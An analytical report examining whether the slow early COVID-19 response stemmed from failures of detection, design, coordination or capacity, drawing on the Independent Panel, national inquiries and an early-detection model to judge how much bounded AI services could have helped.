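# Did the COVID-19 response fail in coordination, or in detection and design?

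## The question and a way to test it

COVID-19 is the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed patients with an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019, and on 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). This was the highest alarm available under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report outbreaks to WHO and WHO responds. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, the main report of the Independent Panel, whose 13 members reviewed the global response, gives a worldwide total of 148 million recorded infections and more than 3 million deaths by late April 2021.

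Why was the world so slow to contain COVID-19? This report tests the claim that people noticed the disease and designed vaccines quickly, and that most of the time was lost while institutions waited for one another to confirm, permit, pay or begin.

The Panel's account gives this claim some support. Wuhan's health commission alerted the city's hospitals on 30 December 2019, and WHO knew about it the next day. Vaccine development is one of the few areas where the Panel found early action "to good effect". The Panel also contrasts the instant sharing of open data with the slower, step-by-step verification under the IHR. But it complains of depleted stockpiles, underfunded health systems and leaders who dismissed scientific advice as well, and none of those is obviously a problem between institutions, so the claim could easily be half right.

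### Why the answer matters for AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposes that very capable AI could take the form of a large and growing collection of services, each of which performs tasks that people want done. Writers on the subject have usually pictured a single mind-like agent that pursues goals across the whole world. In Drexler's proposal, developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection can come to cover almost any task without a general agent at the centre. Agents still exist, but Drexler said in a talk at EA Global (2018) that "in this picture agents are not central, they are products."

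The relevant unit for a pandemic is the bounded AI service, a system that does one defined task with set inputs, outputs, resources and an end point, and pursues no goals beyond that task. Drexler's examples include language translation and design engineering, where a person can specify the work and inspect the result. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

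Biodefence, the work of preventing and containing outbreaks, is a test of how much bounded AI services can do. If the months lost in 2020 were spent finding the virus or designing vaccines, such services could have saved many of them. If the months were spent getting ministries, laboratories, companies and WHO to act together, the proposal needs a further argument, because people dispute whether coordination can be divided into services at all. A sceptic could say that only a general agent with a wide remit would have helped, or that no AI would have.

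### The Independent Panel and the national inquiries

On 19 May 2020, WHO's member states adopted the World Health Assembly resolution *COVID-19 response*, in which they asked WHO's director-general to start an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" of the international response. He set up the Panel to do this and appointed as co-chairs Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. They chose the other eleven members and announced them in September 2020.

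The Independent Panel worked for eight months. According to its companion volume of testimony, *No more pandemics!* (2021), it received more than 100 submissions and held fifteen expert round tables, six webinars with front-line workers, more than 50 briefings and dozens of interviews. The Panel also read internal WHO documents and correspondence, built a day-by-day chronology from December 2019 to March 2020, and compared the responses of 28 countries. It published its main report on 12 May 2021.

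In its press release, the Independent Panel (2021) concluded that the system had failed to protect people, that the PHEIC declaration took too long, that February 2020 was "a lost month", and that the system remained "clearly unfit" to stop another new and highly infectious pathogen. The Panel's summary found weak links at every point in the chain: inconsistent and underfunded preparation, a slow and meek alert system, an under-powered WHO, a response that deepened inequality, and absent political leadership. In its main report, the Panel blamed the scale of the disaster on poor strategic choices, unwillingness to tackle inequalities, and an uncoordinated system. Of these three causes, only the last is clearly a failure of coordination.

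National inquiries have taken longer and examined single governments in more depth. Sweden's Corona Commission finished in February 2022. Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry reported in October 2024, and New Zealand's Royal Commission completed its first phase that November. The largest body of findings comes from Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page lists volumes on preparedness (18 July 2024), core decision-making and political governance (20 November 2025), healthcare systems (19 March 2026), vaccines and therapeutics (16 April 2026) and procurement (14 July 2026). The inquiry's *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026) followed on 20 October, and its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) on 19 November.

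### What inquiries can show, and where they mislead

Inquiries are among the best sources for dates and for who knew what on a given day, because they see papers that outsiders do not and can compare participants' accounts. They are less reliable on causes.

The Panel acknowledges that it reviewed the response with hindsight. In the first week of January 2020, an official had to weigh the report of a pneumonia cluster as one alert among others, without knowing that it would become a pandemic. A delay therefore counts against an official only if the evidence that should have ended it was already available. The online version of the Panel's chronology helps to check this, because it separates the evidence available at the time from what researchers established afterwards.

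Testimony brings a different bias. Much of the Panel's material came from interviews with governments and international organisations, and from submissions by WHO's member states, all of whom had reputations at stake. Such witnesses can comfortably say that the system was badly coordinated, because this accuses nobody in particular. The claim may still be true, but an inquiry will probably hear it more often than an admission from a witness who had the figures and waited.

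The mandate also affects how much weight the findings deserve. The World Health Assembly asked for lessons from the "WHO-coordinated international health response", listed WHO's mechanisms and the working of the IHR among the subjects to examine, and requested recommendations for improvement. A body with that assignment will look hardest at how institutions work together, and at faults for which it can propose a reform. Its finding that coordination was poor is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Its praise for doctors and vaccine developers is somewhat stronger evidence, because nothing in the assignment encouraged that conclusion.

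Inquiries also want to know how much harm a delay caused, which archives don't record. To estimate it, they use counterfactual models, which simulate what would have happened if one thing, such as the date of a lockdown, had been different. The results depend on the modeller's assumptions and are difficult to present fairly. In February 2026 the head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the UK Inquiry about how its second report had presented modelling.

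A more pointed criticism was that the Panel avoided assigning blame. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, called its report a frank assessment of failure at every level. But in remarks to the journal *Science* that the O'Neill Institute (2021) republished, he said it had passed up the chance "to identify fault honestly where it occurs". World Politics Review accused the Panel of "pulling its punches" over China's early failings and of offering no way to make states comply. There were also questions about the Panel's independence. The Canadian broadcaster CKOM reported that both co-chairs had previous ties to WHO, which funded the work. The members included Zhong Nanshan, who directs a national research centre for respiratory disease in China, and Preeti Sudan, a former health secretary of India.

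The Panel had said that it meant to understand events, not to assign blame, but it did make some criticism of China. The Los Angeles Times' *China, WHO should have acted faster to stop COVID-19 pandemic, panel says* (2021) quotes its interim finding that local and national authorities there could have applied health measures "more forcefully" in January 2020. Gostin's complaint still bears on the claim, because when a review doesn't identify who waited, one government's inaction becomes a failing of "the system", which sounds like poor coordination.

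### Five terms

Almost any human failing can pass for bad coordination if the word is loose enough. Five definitions keep the claim from winning that way.

- Detection is noticing that a new disease is spreading and identifying what causes it.
- Design is working out the technical content of a test, drug or vaccine, such as a vaccine's genetic sequence.
- Coordination is getting separate institutions to act in ways that fit together, including who does what, when, and on whose authority.
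- Capacity is the physical and human means to carry out a task at scale: laboratories, factories, stockpiles and trained staff.
- A decision failure is a delay in which one authority had the information and the power to act and did not act.

If a prime minister has read the warnings and can order restrictions that afternoon but waits a fortnight, that is a decision failure. An empty mask warehouse is a lack of capacity, even if a better-organised government would have filled it years earlier. A rough test for coordination is to imagine that every institution involved had agreed on the same plan on the same day. If the delay would still have happened, coordination was not the cause. Design includes working out a vaccine's sequence but not the trials that show whether the vaccine works, which are a separate step and take additional time.

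British testing shows why failures need to be classified carefully. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news account of the seventh UK report, the country developed a reliable test in January 2020, but "a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity" halted widespread community testing by March. Design had plainly succeeded, but the quoted phrase doesn't distinguish between having too few laboratories, which is a capacity problem, and having enough but failing to connect them, which is a coordination problem and would have needed a quite different remedy.

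Some cases will be hard to classify. WHO's director-general makes the final decision on declaring a PHEIC but must first consider the advice of an expert committee, which was split when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. The extra week before the declaration could count as a decision failure or a coordination failure, depending on how free one thinks he really was to decide.

### Five questions

For each task in the response, from noticing the outbreak to sharing vaccine doses, the test asks:

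1. How long did it take?
2. Did the capability to do it faster already exist?
3. What was the next step waiting for?
4. How much time could a bounded AI service have saved?
5. What was that time worth?

How long a task took depends on when one starts counting. Detection looks quick if it begins when doctors in Wuhan grew suspicious, and slower if it begins with the first infection, a date nobody knows. The second question matters because if a laboratory could already do the job but lacked permission or money, a better machine would have gone unused too, which suggests that technology was not the obstacle.

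An estimate of time saved has to include the time the service itself would need, including the time people would spend supplying its inputs and checking its output before acting on it. For example, a program that can identify viruses in minutes saves no time while nobody has access to the samples.

The value of acting a day sooner depends heavily on the stage of the outbreak. Early on, when cases double every *d* days, acting *t* days sooner divides the number of cases at the moment of action by 2^(*t*/*d*). With an assumed doubling time of four days, acting twelve days sooner leaves an eighth as many cases to trace and isolate. This calculation no longer applies once growth has slowed, but a day can still matter greatly. When the Panel wrote its report, COVID-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day. That figure gives a sense of scale, but vaccinating people a day sooner would not have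 prevented all of those deaths, because doses reach people gradually and protect them imperfectly.

The question that decides most cases is which step the rest of the response was waiting for. That step is the binding constraint, and speeding up any other step would have gained nothing. For example, an imaginary country needs a test for a new virus. Scientists take 10 days to design one, and the regulator takes 5 more to approve it. Meanwhile, the health ministry spends 40 days equipping laboratories and training staff. Testing can start only when both the approved test and the laboratories are ready.

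| Case | Approved test ready | Laboratories ready | Testing starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI service | Day 15 | Day 40 | Day 40 |
| AI cuts design from 10 days to 1 | Day 6 | Day 40 | Day 40 |
| Ministry cuts laboratory work from 40 days to 10 | Day 15 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
| Both changes | Day 6 | Day 10 | Day 10 |

A design service that works ten times as fast does not bring testing forward in this country, because the finished test waits 34 days for a laboratory. Once the ministry has fixed its laboratories, the same service brings testing forward by 5 days. The value of a service therefore depends on what everyone else has done, and a constraint that did not delay testing in 2020 may do so next time.

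When steps instead run strictly one after another, a day saved on any of them usually means a day saved at the end, unless one of the steps happens only on fixed dates. If a committee meets only on Thursdays, it will answer a report that arrives on Monday no sooner than one that arrives on Wednesday.

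## Noticing a new disease

Doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19 because some of their pneumonia patients did not improve with the usual treatment. According to the Independent Panel, doctors sent a sample from one such patient to a private laboratory on 24 December 2019. By 27 December a genomics company in Guangzhou had sequenced most of the virus, apparently from that sample. Geopolitical Monitor's *COVID-19 Early Events Timeline* records that the sequence was strikingly similar to that of the SARS coronavirus. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a related disease, killed 774 people in 2003.

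One family gave a hint that people could infect each other. A woman treated on 26 December had been to the Huanan Seafood Market, like many of the early patients. Her husband and son had not, but their chest scans looked similar to hers.

On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. In one, it told them to count the similar patients they had received in the past week and report the numbers by 4 p.m., according to the translation in the GDELT Project's *What did early Chinese language reporting of COVID-19 describe it as*. Copies were circulating online that evening. Li Wenliang, a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, warned former classmates in a chat group that day, and the authorities summoned him for questioning several hours later.

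The next morning a Chinese business publication, Finance Sina, reported on one of the notices. WHO then learned of the outbreak by three routes on the same day:

- Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw the media reports and emailed WHO through the IHR reporting system to ask for more information.
- ProMED, a volunteer-led service that emails outbreak reports to about 85,000 subscribers, published a machine translation of the Finance Sina story. WHO's monitoring software picked this up and alerted headquarters in Geneva.
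- WHO's office in China found a public bulletin about 27 cases on the commission's website, as WHO notes in its own timeline.

All three routes began with the same health commission, two with its leaked notice and one with its bulletin, so they were less robust than three independent routes would have been. If Wuhan's hospitals had not already reported their patients, Taiwan, ProMED and WHO's software would have had nothing to find.

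### What the software did

WHO's monitoring software, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), collects news articles, government web pages and social media posts in many languages, and analysts search them for signs of an outbreak. Two other automated systems became famous in early 2020. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, scans similar material and sends out alerts. BlueDot, a company in Toronto, does the same for paying clients.

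Press accounts from 2020 often say that AI beat the humans, or beat WHO. The order is easier to judge with every time converted to Wuhan's clock:

| Wuhan time, 31 December 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 a.m. | A ProMED editor in New York starts work on a report |
| 11:14 a.m. | EIOS collects its first article on the cluster |
| 12:12 p.m. | HealthMap sends an automated alert |
| 12:59 p.m. | ProMED publishes its report |
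| Afternoon | Wuhan's health commission publishes its bulletin |
| 11 p.m. | BlueDot notifies its clients |

The EIOS time comes from the European Commission, whose research centre helped build the system. The times for HealthMap and the ProMED editor come from the Associated Press's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans*, which put HealthMap about half an hour ahead of ProMED. The gap was 47 minutes if the time stamp on the ProMED post is in US Eastern time.

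HealthMap's lead was real but not very useful. It issued a one-line alert that seven people were in critical condition and rated the urgency at three out of five. Its own researchers took days to recognise the alert's importance. Marjorie Pollack, the ProMED editor, had started work four hours before the alert, after a contact emailed her a link to a Chinese forum. She told *Science*, in an article republished by the Pulitzer Center (2020), that the chatter fitted "the been there, done that déjà vu for SARS".

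ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) shows what the extra 47 minutes added. Most of the post is rough machine translation, but it includes the commission's definition of an unexplained case: fever of at least 38°C, signs of pneumonia on a scan, low or normal white blood cells, and no clear improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. It also reports 27 cases, seven of them critical. A moderator who had worked on SARS reports then compared the rumours with those of 2003 and asked whether laboratories had tested for influenza or ruled out legionnaires' disease.

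Human judgement was also fallible. The same moderator praised the local government's transparency just below a translated report that listed "public opinion control" among the measures under way. Software that scans the news depends on people being willing to post it, and *COVID-19 and China* (Lawrence, 2020), a chronology for the US Congress, discusses episodes in which Chinese authorities sought to discipline people who shared information about the outbreak.

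EIOS had collected an article 105 minutes before ProMED published its post, but according to the Panel, it was the ProMED post that alerted headquarters. An article in a database becomes a warning only when a person or program picks it out from thousands of others and reports why it matters.

BlueDot's message was more informative than HealthMap's. Warner, in *Coronavirus*, reports that it described more than 20 cases of a severe respiratory syndrome of unidentified cause and linked them to the market. It arrived about a week before WHO's public warnings, as Warner notes, but by then WHO already knew about the cases and Wuhan's bulletin had been online for hours. Fortune (2020) put HealthMap a day ahead of BlueDot, although the actual gap was about eleven hours.

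BlueDot did better at predicting where the disease would spread. In early January its founder and a Toronto physician used flight data to list the cities most exposed to travellers from Wuhan, with destinations in Thailand and Japan near the top. Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January and Japan reported one on 16 January. Heavy air traffic made these fairly natural guesses, but the forecast was specific and came before the cases appeared.

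Better software for scanning Chinese news could have saved perhaps half a day at most, because the commission's notices reached the internet on the evening of 30 December and EIOS held an article by 11:14 the next morning. Saving weeks would have required finding the virus before the commission wrote its notices, by testing patients, sewage or travellers.

### A model of earlier detection

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, estimated what such testing would have achieved. They compared three systems:

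- Hospital monitoring tests emergency patients with severe signs of infection for high-priority virus families, such as coronaviruses.
- Wastewater monitoring tests sewage at city treatment plants every day.
- Air travel monitoring tests passengers with symptoms on incoming international flights.

Their model is a branching process, which simulates an outbreak as a family tree of infections. It starts with one infected person. Each infected person infects a random number of others, and the average is the basic reproduction number, *R*₀. These numbers come from a negative binomial distribution, so many people infect nobody while a few infect many. The program randomly determines whether each new infection is detected. For hospital monitoring, the probability of detection is the probability that an infected person becomes ill enough to go to hospital. Detection happens after a delay, and the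 simulation stops once a set number of people have been detected.

Sewage testing had to be analyzed differently because a plant can sample only a small part of what flows through it. A larger city therefore needs more infections before a test turns positive. Liu and colleagues estimated the test's sensitivity using early 2020 data from 47 American sampling sites, where the median was 2.5 newly reported cases a day per 100,000 people.

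To check the model, they used it to predict when each of the 50 US states would find its first case. They gathered the actual dates from press releases and news reports, and took estimates of the true number of infections from earlier research. The predictions were off by an average of 0.97 weeks.

This check is encouraging, but it is weaker than it looks because most states found their first case in a traveller. It therefore tested the growth of the outbreak and the detection of travellers, not hospital or sewage monitoring. Liu and colleagues also had no good estimate of the chance of detecting an infected traveller. They chose 10%, between a minimum of 3% (if only those who need hospital care are detected) and a maximum of 55% (if everyone with symptoms is).

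For Wuhan, they ran 100 simulations of each system. They compared the results with the estimated number of infections on 29 December, the day the city's health authorities first received a report of the outbreak.

| System | Average infections at detection | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Actual detection | 3,413 | |
| Hospital monitoring | 2,292 | 0.43 weeks earlier |
| Wastewater monitoring | 4,575 | Later |
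| Air travel monitoring | | No gain |

Hospital monitoring would have gained about three days. Air travel monitoring did badly because few people are infected, ill and on an international flight at the same time. Liu and colleagues concluded that early detection systems "would not have changed the course of COVID-19".

### The formula

They also derived a formula that approximates the simulations:

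expected infections at detection ≈ *d* × *R*₀^*g* / *p*

Here *d* is the number of infected people the system must detect before it raises the alarm, and *p* is the chance that it detects any given infected person. The delay *g* is the time, in generations, from the infection of the last person needed until the system detects that person. A generation is the time one round of infections takes to produce the next.

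The first part of the formula, *d*/*p*, is the average number of infections it takes to detect *d* cases when the system catches a fraction *p* of infected people. If it catches 3 in every 100, it takes about 33 infections on average to catch one person and 333 to catch ten. The second part accounts for the outbreak's growth between the tenth person's infection and their arrival at hospital. Each generation multiplies the outbreak by *R*₀, so *g* generations multiply it by *R*₀^*g*.

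Liu and colleagues use *R*₀ = 2.5 and *p* = 0.03 for COVID-19. If we also assume, for illustration, a threshold of ten patients and a delay of two generations, the expected number of infections at detection is 10 × 2.5² / 0.03, or about 2,080. The table shows how the result changes when one value changes, assuming a generation lasts a week.

| Change | *d* | *g* | *p* | Infections at detection | Time gained |
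|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0.03 | 2,083 | |
| Catch twice as many of the infected | 10 | 2 | 0.06 | 1,042 | 5 days |
| Cut the delay by one generation | 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 833 | 7 days |
| Raise the alarm at the first patient | 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 208 | 18 days |

The number of patients needed to trigger an alarm makes the biggest difference here. An alarm at the first patient comes two and a half weeks sooner than one at the tenth, but its timing depends more on chance. In about one outbreak in ten, more than 75 people would be infected before the first person who would go on to need hospital care. Acting on a single patient also leads to false alarms, since a contaminated sample or a harmless relative of a known virus could set off an investigation.

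The other two values are harder to change. Most of the delay in hospital monitoring is the time people take to become seriously ill, which computers cannot shorten. To detect twice as many infected people, a city would have to test those with milder illness, which takes more swabs, staff and laboratory time.

A bounded AI service could help most with the threshold for acting on a positive result. Given a sequence from one patient, it could compare the virus with known ones, check for contamination, search hospital records for similar patients and recommend a repeat test. If that made a single positive result reliable enough to act on, it would be far more useful than scanning the news faster. A laboratory would still have to test the patient first.

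### How far to trust the three days

The figure of 3,413 infections is itself an estimate. Liu and colleagues took it from another group's simulations of the early epidemic, keeping only the quarter with the most cases and hospital admissions because Wuhan had at least six COVID-19 patients in hospital by 29 December. That selection is sensible, but it raises the estimate of what actually happened and so makes hospital monitoring look better by comparison. The three-day gain is also less than half the average error in the check against US states. It is safer to conclude that a system of this design would have gained a few days at most than to treat the three days as a measurement.

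The wastewater result depends on the size of Wuhan's sewage catchments, which serve about 650,000 people each. In the model, sewage monitoring would have detected the outbreak earlier than it was actually detected if the catchment had fewer than 480,000 people, and the median catchment worldwide has only 30,000. The result is therefore weak evidence against sewage monitoring in general. Liu and colleagues also could not test the model's wastewater estimates well against real data. They tried Massachusetts, but the first sewage sample there was already positive, so they could set only an upper limit on the number of infections at detection.

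Some of their results for other diseases are much larger. For example, hospital monitoring could have caught HIV/AIDS 110 weeks earlier. But they had no data on how many people were infected when these diseases were discovered, so they assumed that ordinary medicine catches each case two-thirds as often as hospital monitoring would, a ratio they had fitted to COVID-19 in Wuhan. Under their formula, hospital monitoring then detects every outbreak when it is about a third smaller. Because HIV spreads slowly, that difference in size amounts to about two years.

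At the growth rate in the model, one infection takes eight or nine weeks to grow to 3,400, which puts the first infection around the end of October or the start of November. That date could easily be wrong by weeks, because chance strongly affects the spread when only a handful of people are infected. The first patient with a laboratory-confirmed infection in an early Chinese study fell ill on 1 December and had no link to the market.

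Hospitals could not have detected the disease for much of those eight weeks. The Panel's 41 confirmed early patients entered hospital between 16 December and 2 January. If Wuhan's hospitals had tested every severe pneumonia patient from the start, got results in three days as the Guangzhou company apparently did, and reported the first positive at once, they might have raised the alarm around 19 December, ten days before the actual report. At the model's growth rate, about 900 people would have been infected by then instead of 3,400. There may have been earlier patients whom nobody tested, in which case hospitals could have raised the alarm even sooner.

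The best case for broader genetic sequencing is that it could find a virus from a family nobody had thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it doesn't require a doctor to suspect anything in particular. Tests for known virus families would probably have been enough in 2019, because the new virus was a coronavirus. Ebola, MERS and the 2009 influenza also came from known families.

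Liu and colleagues assumed that each system was already running where the outbreak began. Nobody knows in advance which city that will be, so a real programme would have to cover many cities that never see a new disease. The US government has proposed spending $5.3 billion over seven to ten years on early warning and monitoring.

### AI outbreak detection since 2019

The use of AI to scan the news for outbreaks has spread. WHO launched a new version of EIOS in 2025, with more data sources and more AI, and according to *Public health round-up*, over 110 countries and about 30 organisations use the system. The announcement doesn't give the number of outbreaks the new version has found before people did, the number it has missed, or its false alarm rate.

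Those figures would have to come from prospective use, where the system issues alerts before anyone knows the outcome. Retrospective tests are easier to pass, because researchers already know which disease, city and week to look at. Their results can also depend on small details. *Monitoring online media reports for the early detection of unknown diseases*, which retrospectively compared ProMED, HealthMap and a third system, ranked ProMED first, one day ahead of the official notification. But by time of posting, HealthMap was ahead of ProMED, and ProMED was only hours ahead of Wuhan's bulletin. Time zones may explain part of the difference, since ProMED's post is dated 30 December, although it was already the 31st in Wuhan.

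Live use exposed flaws in Google Flu Trends, for example, which estimated influenza in the United States from people's searches. At first its estimates matched official figures that came out about two weeks later. From 2011 to 2013 it overestimated flu, largely because Google's researchers had not retrained it as search habits changed. It also counted searches about flu news as signs of infection.

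Prospective results are better for known diseases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run an annual flu forecasting competition since 2013. Roughly half of the entries use machine learning, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University has won five times. But these teams know what they are looking for and have past flu seasons to learn from, which is not the case with a new disease.

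WHO's experience during the pandemic suggests a more modest use for AI, which is sorting incoming reports. By the end of March 2020, EIOS was collecting up to 228,000 articles a day. In *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Togami, Griffith and colleagues (2022) report that WHO followed up 4,794 COVID-19 signals through the system in two years and had to assign more analysts to the work. They asked for more automation to help staff handle the volume. Current language models should be good at this, and using them could free analysts to look into the occasional report that deserves a phone call. But the models would not have revealed the Wuhan outbreak before somebody there wrote about it.

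### Classifying the delay

Most of the roughly eight weeks before 29 December were lost because laboratories lacked the capacity to test for a new virus. No one is known to have tested positive before the last week of December. Even if every hospital and ministry had agreed on a plan, they would still have needed laboratories that routinely tested pneumonia patients for unfamiliar viruses. Part of the time could not have been recovered, because almost nobody was ill enough to test. The doctors were quick, as the Panel says, but the virus had already infected thousands of people.

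From 27 to 30 December, a company had a sequence that looked like SARS, hospitals had the patients, and the health commission had the power to alert the city. The delay was a coordination failure if the commission did not yet know about the sequence, and a decision failure if it did. In the first case, a rule that sent such results straight to the commission could have saved up to three days, about as much as hospital monitoring saved in the model. An AI service could have alerted the commission in seconds, but only if someone had authorised it to share a patient's results with the government.

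The news reached WHO less than a day after the notices went out. Faster alerts would have made almost no difference from then on, because WHO was waiting for China to confirm them.

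## Verifying the signal and raising the alarm

WHO learned of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019 and declared a public health emergency of international concern 30 days later. It spent most of that time waiting for the Chinese government, because the International Health Regulations left it to the affected state to confirm an outbreak, share the details and let foreign experts in.

### How the alarm worked in 2020

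The IHR set two deadlines, which the Independent Panel describes in its main report. When local staff find an urgent event, they must report it to the national authorities at once, and those authorities have 48 hours to assess it. If they conclude that it could be a PHEIC, they must notify WHO within 24 hours, through an office known as the national focal point. An event could be a PHEIC if it meets at least two of four criteria:

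- It has a serious impact on public health.
- It is unusual or unexpected.
- It carries a significant risk of international spread.
- It carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

SARS, polio, smallpox and any new subtype of influenza count automatically, but officials had to use the criteria to judge a new virus that only resembled SARS.

WHO can also act first by asking a state to verify a rumour. Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, told reporters that states then have 24 to 48 hours to answer, according to the South China Morning Post.

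The affected state can also present its views to the Emergency Committee, the expert group that advises the director-general on a PHEIC. Declaring a PHEIC did not require any state to act.

China came close to meeting the deadlines. If the 72 hours began with Wuhan's notices to hospitals on 30 December, they ended on 2 January. WHO asked for information on 1 and 2 January, and China's National Health Commission briefed it on 3 January. The Panel dates WHO's formal request for verification to 3 January, which would mean China answered the same day.

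After the first report, a state had to keep WHO informed but had no deadline in hours, and most of January was lost at this stage. The Independent Panel complains in *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a companion to its main report, that some of the IHR's requirements for sharing information are too vague and that details of the cases did not arrive quickly enough.

### The 30 days

| Dates | Days | What the next step was waiting for |
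|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 3 January | 3 | China's answer to WHO's questions |
| 3 to 5 January | 2 | WHO's notice to all governments |
| 5 to 20 January | 15 | China's public confirmation that people were infecting one another |
| 20 to 23 January | 3 | The Emergency Committee's first vote |
| 23 to 30 January | 7 | The director-general's visit to China and a second vote |

At the briefing on 3 January, Chinese officials told WHO about 44 cases. WHO mentioned the cluster on Twitter the next day. On 5 January it alerted every government through the IHR's Event Information System and published its first public notice. Software that drafts and translates such notices might have saved a day or two.

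Taiwan and Hong Kong, which had both suffered badly from SARS, acted on an unverified report. By 1 January, both had announced that they would screen incoming travellers.

### The genome

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, according to the Independent Panel. On 5 January the Shanghai Public Health Centre submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an open-access database. Scientists elsewhere could not read it until 11 January, and WHO dates China's public sharing of the sequence to 12 January. In the meantime, China's disease control agency isolated the virus, and Chinese scientists developed a test.

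Laboratories had nearly all of the sequence nine days before the public did, so they did not cause this delay. The rest of the world was waiting for somebody in China to permit publication or to publish without permission.

The wait mattered because laboratories abroad needed the sequence to design tests. On 13 January, two days after the sequence came out, WHO published its first protocol for a PCR test, which copies a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. If the sequence had come out on 2 January and the work had gone at the same pace, the protocol would have been ready on 4 January. The first patient confirmed outside China flew from Wuhan to Thailand on 8 January, and Thailand confirmed her infection on the 13th. If Thailand had already had a test when she arrived, it might have confirmed the infection up to five days sooner.

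An AI service that designed tests instantly could have saved at most the two days between the release and the protocol. If an outbreak doubles every four days, it grows by about 40% in two days and almost fivefold in nine.

### Confirming human-to-human spread

In the second week of January, the official count was 41 confirmed cases, with no new ones since 3 January, and the government saw no clear evidence that the virus passed easily between people. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records that on 14 January, Chinese health officials warned in a closed conference call of a major public health event. WHO stated in a news release that day that there was no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, but its technical lead said at a press briefing the same day that limited transmission might have occurred, mainly within families.

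Doctors in Wuhan had reason to keep quiet. PBS's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19* reports that police reprimanded several people who had spread news of the outbreak, and that state television called them "rumormongers". The police made Li Wenliang sign a confession. The Chinese government denies that this was suppression and says the police only urged him not to spread unconfirmed information.

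WHO could not investigate on site without China's agreement. On 15 January, its country office obtained permission for a visit to Wuhan, and on 16 January it received a fuller list of cases. The first mission took place on 20 and 21 January.

The mission came too late to reveal much about human-to-human spread, because the question was almost settled by then. WHO's regional office tweeted on 19 January that there was evidence of limited human-to-human transmission, and Chinese experts confirmed it on national television the next day. They added that health workers were among the infected, which is hard to explain if people were catching the virus only at a market. Three days later the authorities locked down Wuhan. A visit in the first week of January might have forced the experts' announcement earlier.

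### The split committee

In the Panel's view, the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the time the Emergency Committee split on 22 and 23 January. This seems right. Two of the four criteria were arguably met as early as 13 January, because the virus was new and had reached Thailand.

But the criteria are mainly for deciding when a state should report an event. The IHR define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through international spread and may require a coordinated response. Reasonable experts can disagree about whether an event is extraordinary. The committee's members could check the four criteria in seconds without a program, so automating the checklist would not have ended their disagreement.

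The director-general then travelled to China. After his return, the committee met again and recommended a PHEIC on 30 January, and he declared one the same day. There were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Reported deaths in China had risen from 25 to 170 in a week, although many of the people who died must have caught the virus before the first meeting.

### Two worlds at different speeds

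The Panel explains the events of January as a collision between "two worlds", the fast one of open data and the slow one of the IHR, in which officials pass information through national governments to WHO under rules on confidentiality, verification and thresholds. The virus moved at the speed of open data. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) quotes an earlier, more generous remark by the Panel that detection and alert "may have been speedy by the standards of earlier novel pathogens".

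The Panel wants signals detected and verified almost instantly, with machine learning to find them and "fast-paced verification and audit functions" to check them. It also recommends giving WHO the power to publish information about an outbreak without a government's approval and to investigate at short notice, with standing visas for its experts.

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a research protocol, says that timely reporting depends on both a state's capacity to detect an outbreak and its willingness to tell others. Machine learning can help a willing government report faster, but its effect on an unwilling one is less clear.

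### Could analysis have replaced disclosure?

On 3 January 2020, an excellent AI service for analysing outbreaks could have searched every patient's hospital records for infected relatives and nurses who had never been to the market, and might have found human-to-human spread within hours. But to do this, WHO would have needed those records, which the Chinese authorities held. National officials were worried enough to hold the call of 14 January, so a lack of analysis was probably not what kept them from warning the public.

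With only the official figures, the service could have done harm, and a better algorithm would only have fitted the false figures more precisely. The official count was stuck at 41, which made the outbreak look as if it was ending, whereas Liu and colleagues' model of Wuhan started from an estimate of about 3,400 infections as early as 29 December.

Outside analysts' best opportunity was to estimate the outbreak's size from infected travellers. If one infected person in 600 flew abroad and tested positive there, the two cases that Thailand and Japan had reported by 16 January would imply about 2 × 600 = 1,200 infections. With only two cases, chance alone would allow for anything from about 150 to 4,300. Not every infected person becomes a confirmed case, but even the low end is more than three times the official count and would have been hard to reconcile with an outbreak confined to one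 market.

This method works without the affected state's permission, but it requires travellers, airports that screen them and a test, and the test depended on the genome. On about 16 January, four days before the announcement on television, it could have shown that the official count was too low. Governments would still have had to trust an estimate with a very wide margin of error over the state's own word.

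China had some rational reasons for silence. By 23 March 2020, 174 countries and territories had imposed travel restrictions, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Any government that reports a new disease can expect similar restrictions, and the Panel notes that officials at every level see only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak.

Better outside analysis might weaken the incentive to hide an outbreak, because a government gains less from secrecy if foreigners will discover the outbreak within a fortnight anyway. It might also lead secretive governments to restrict the sequences, flight data and social media posts that the analysis relies on. We can't tell from the evidence from 2020 which effect would be larger.

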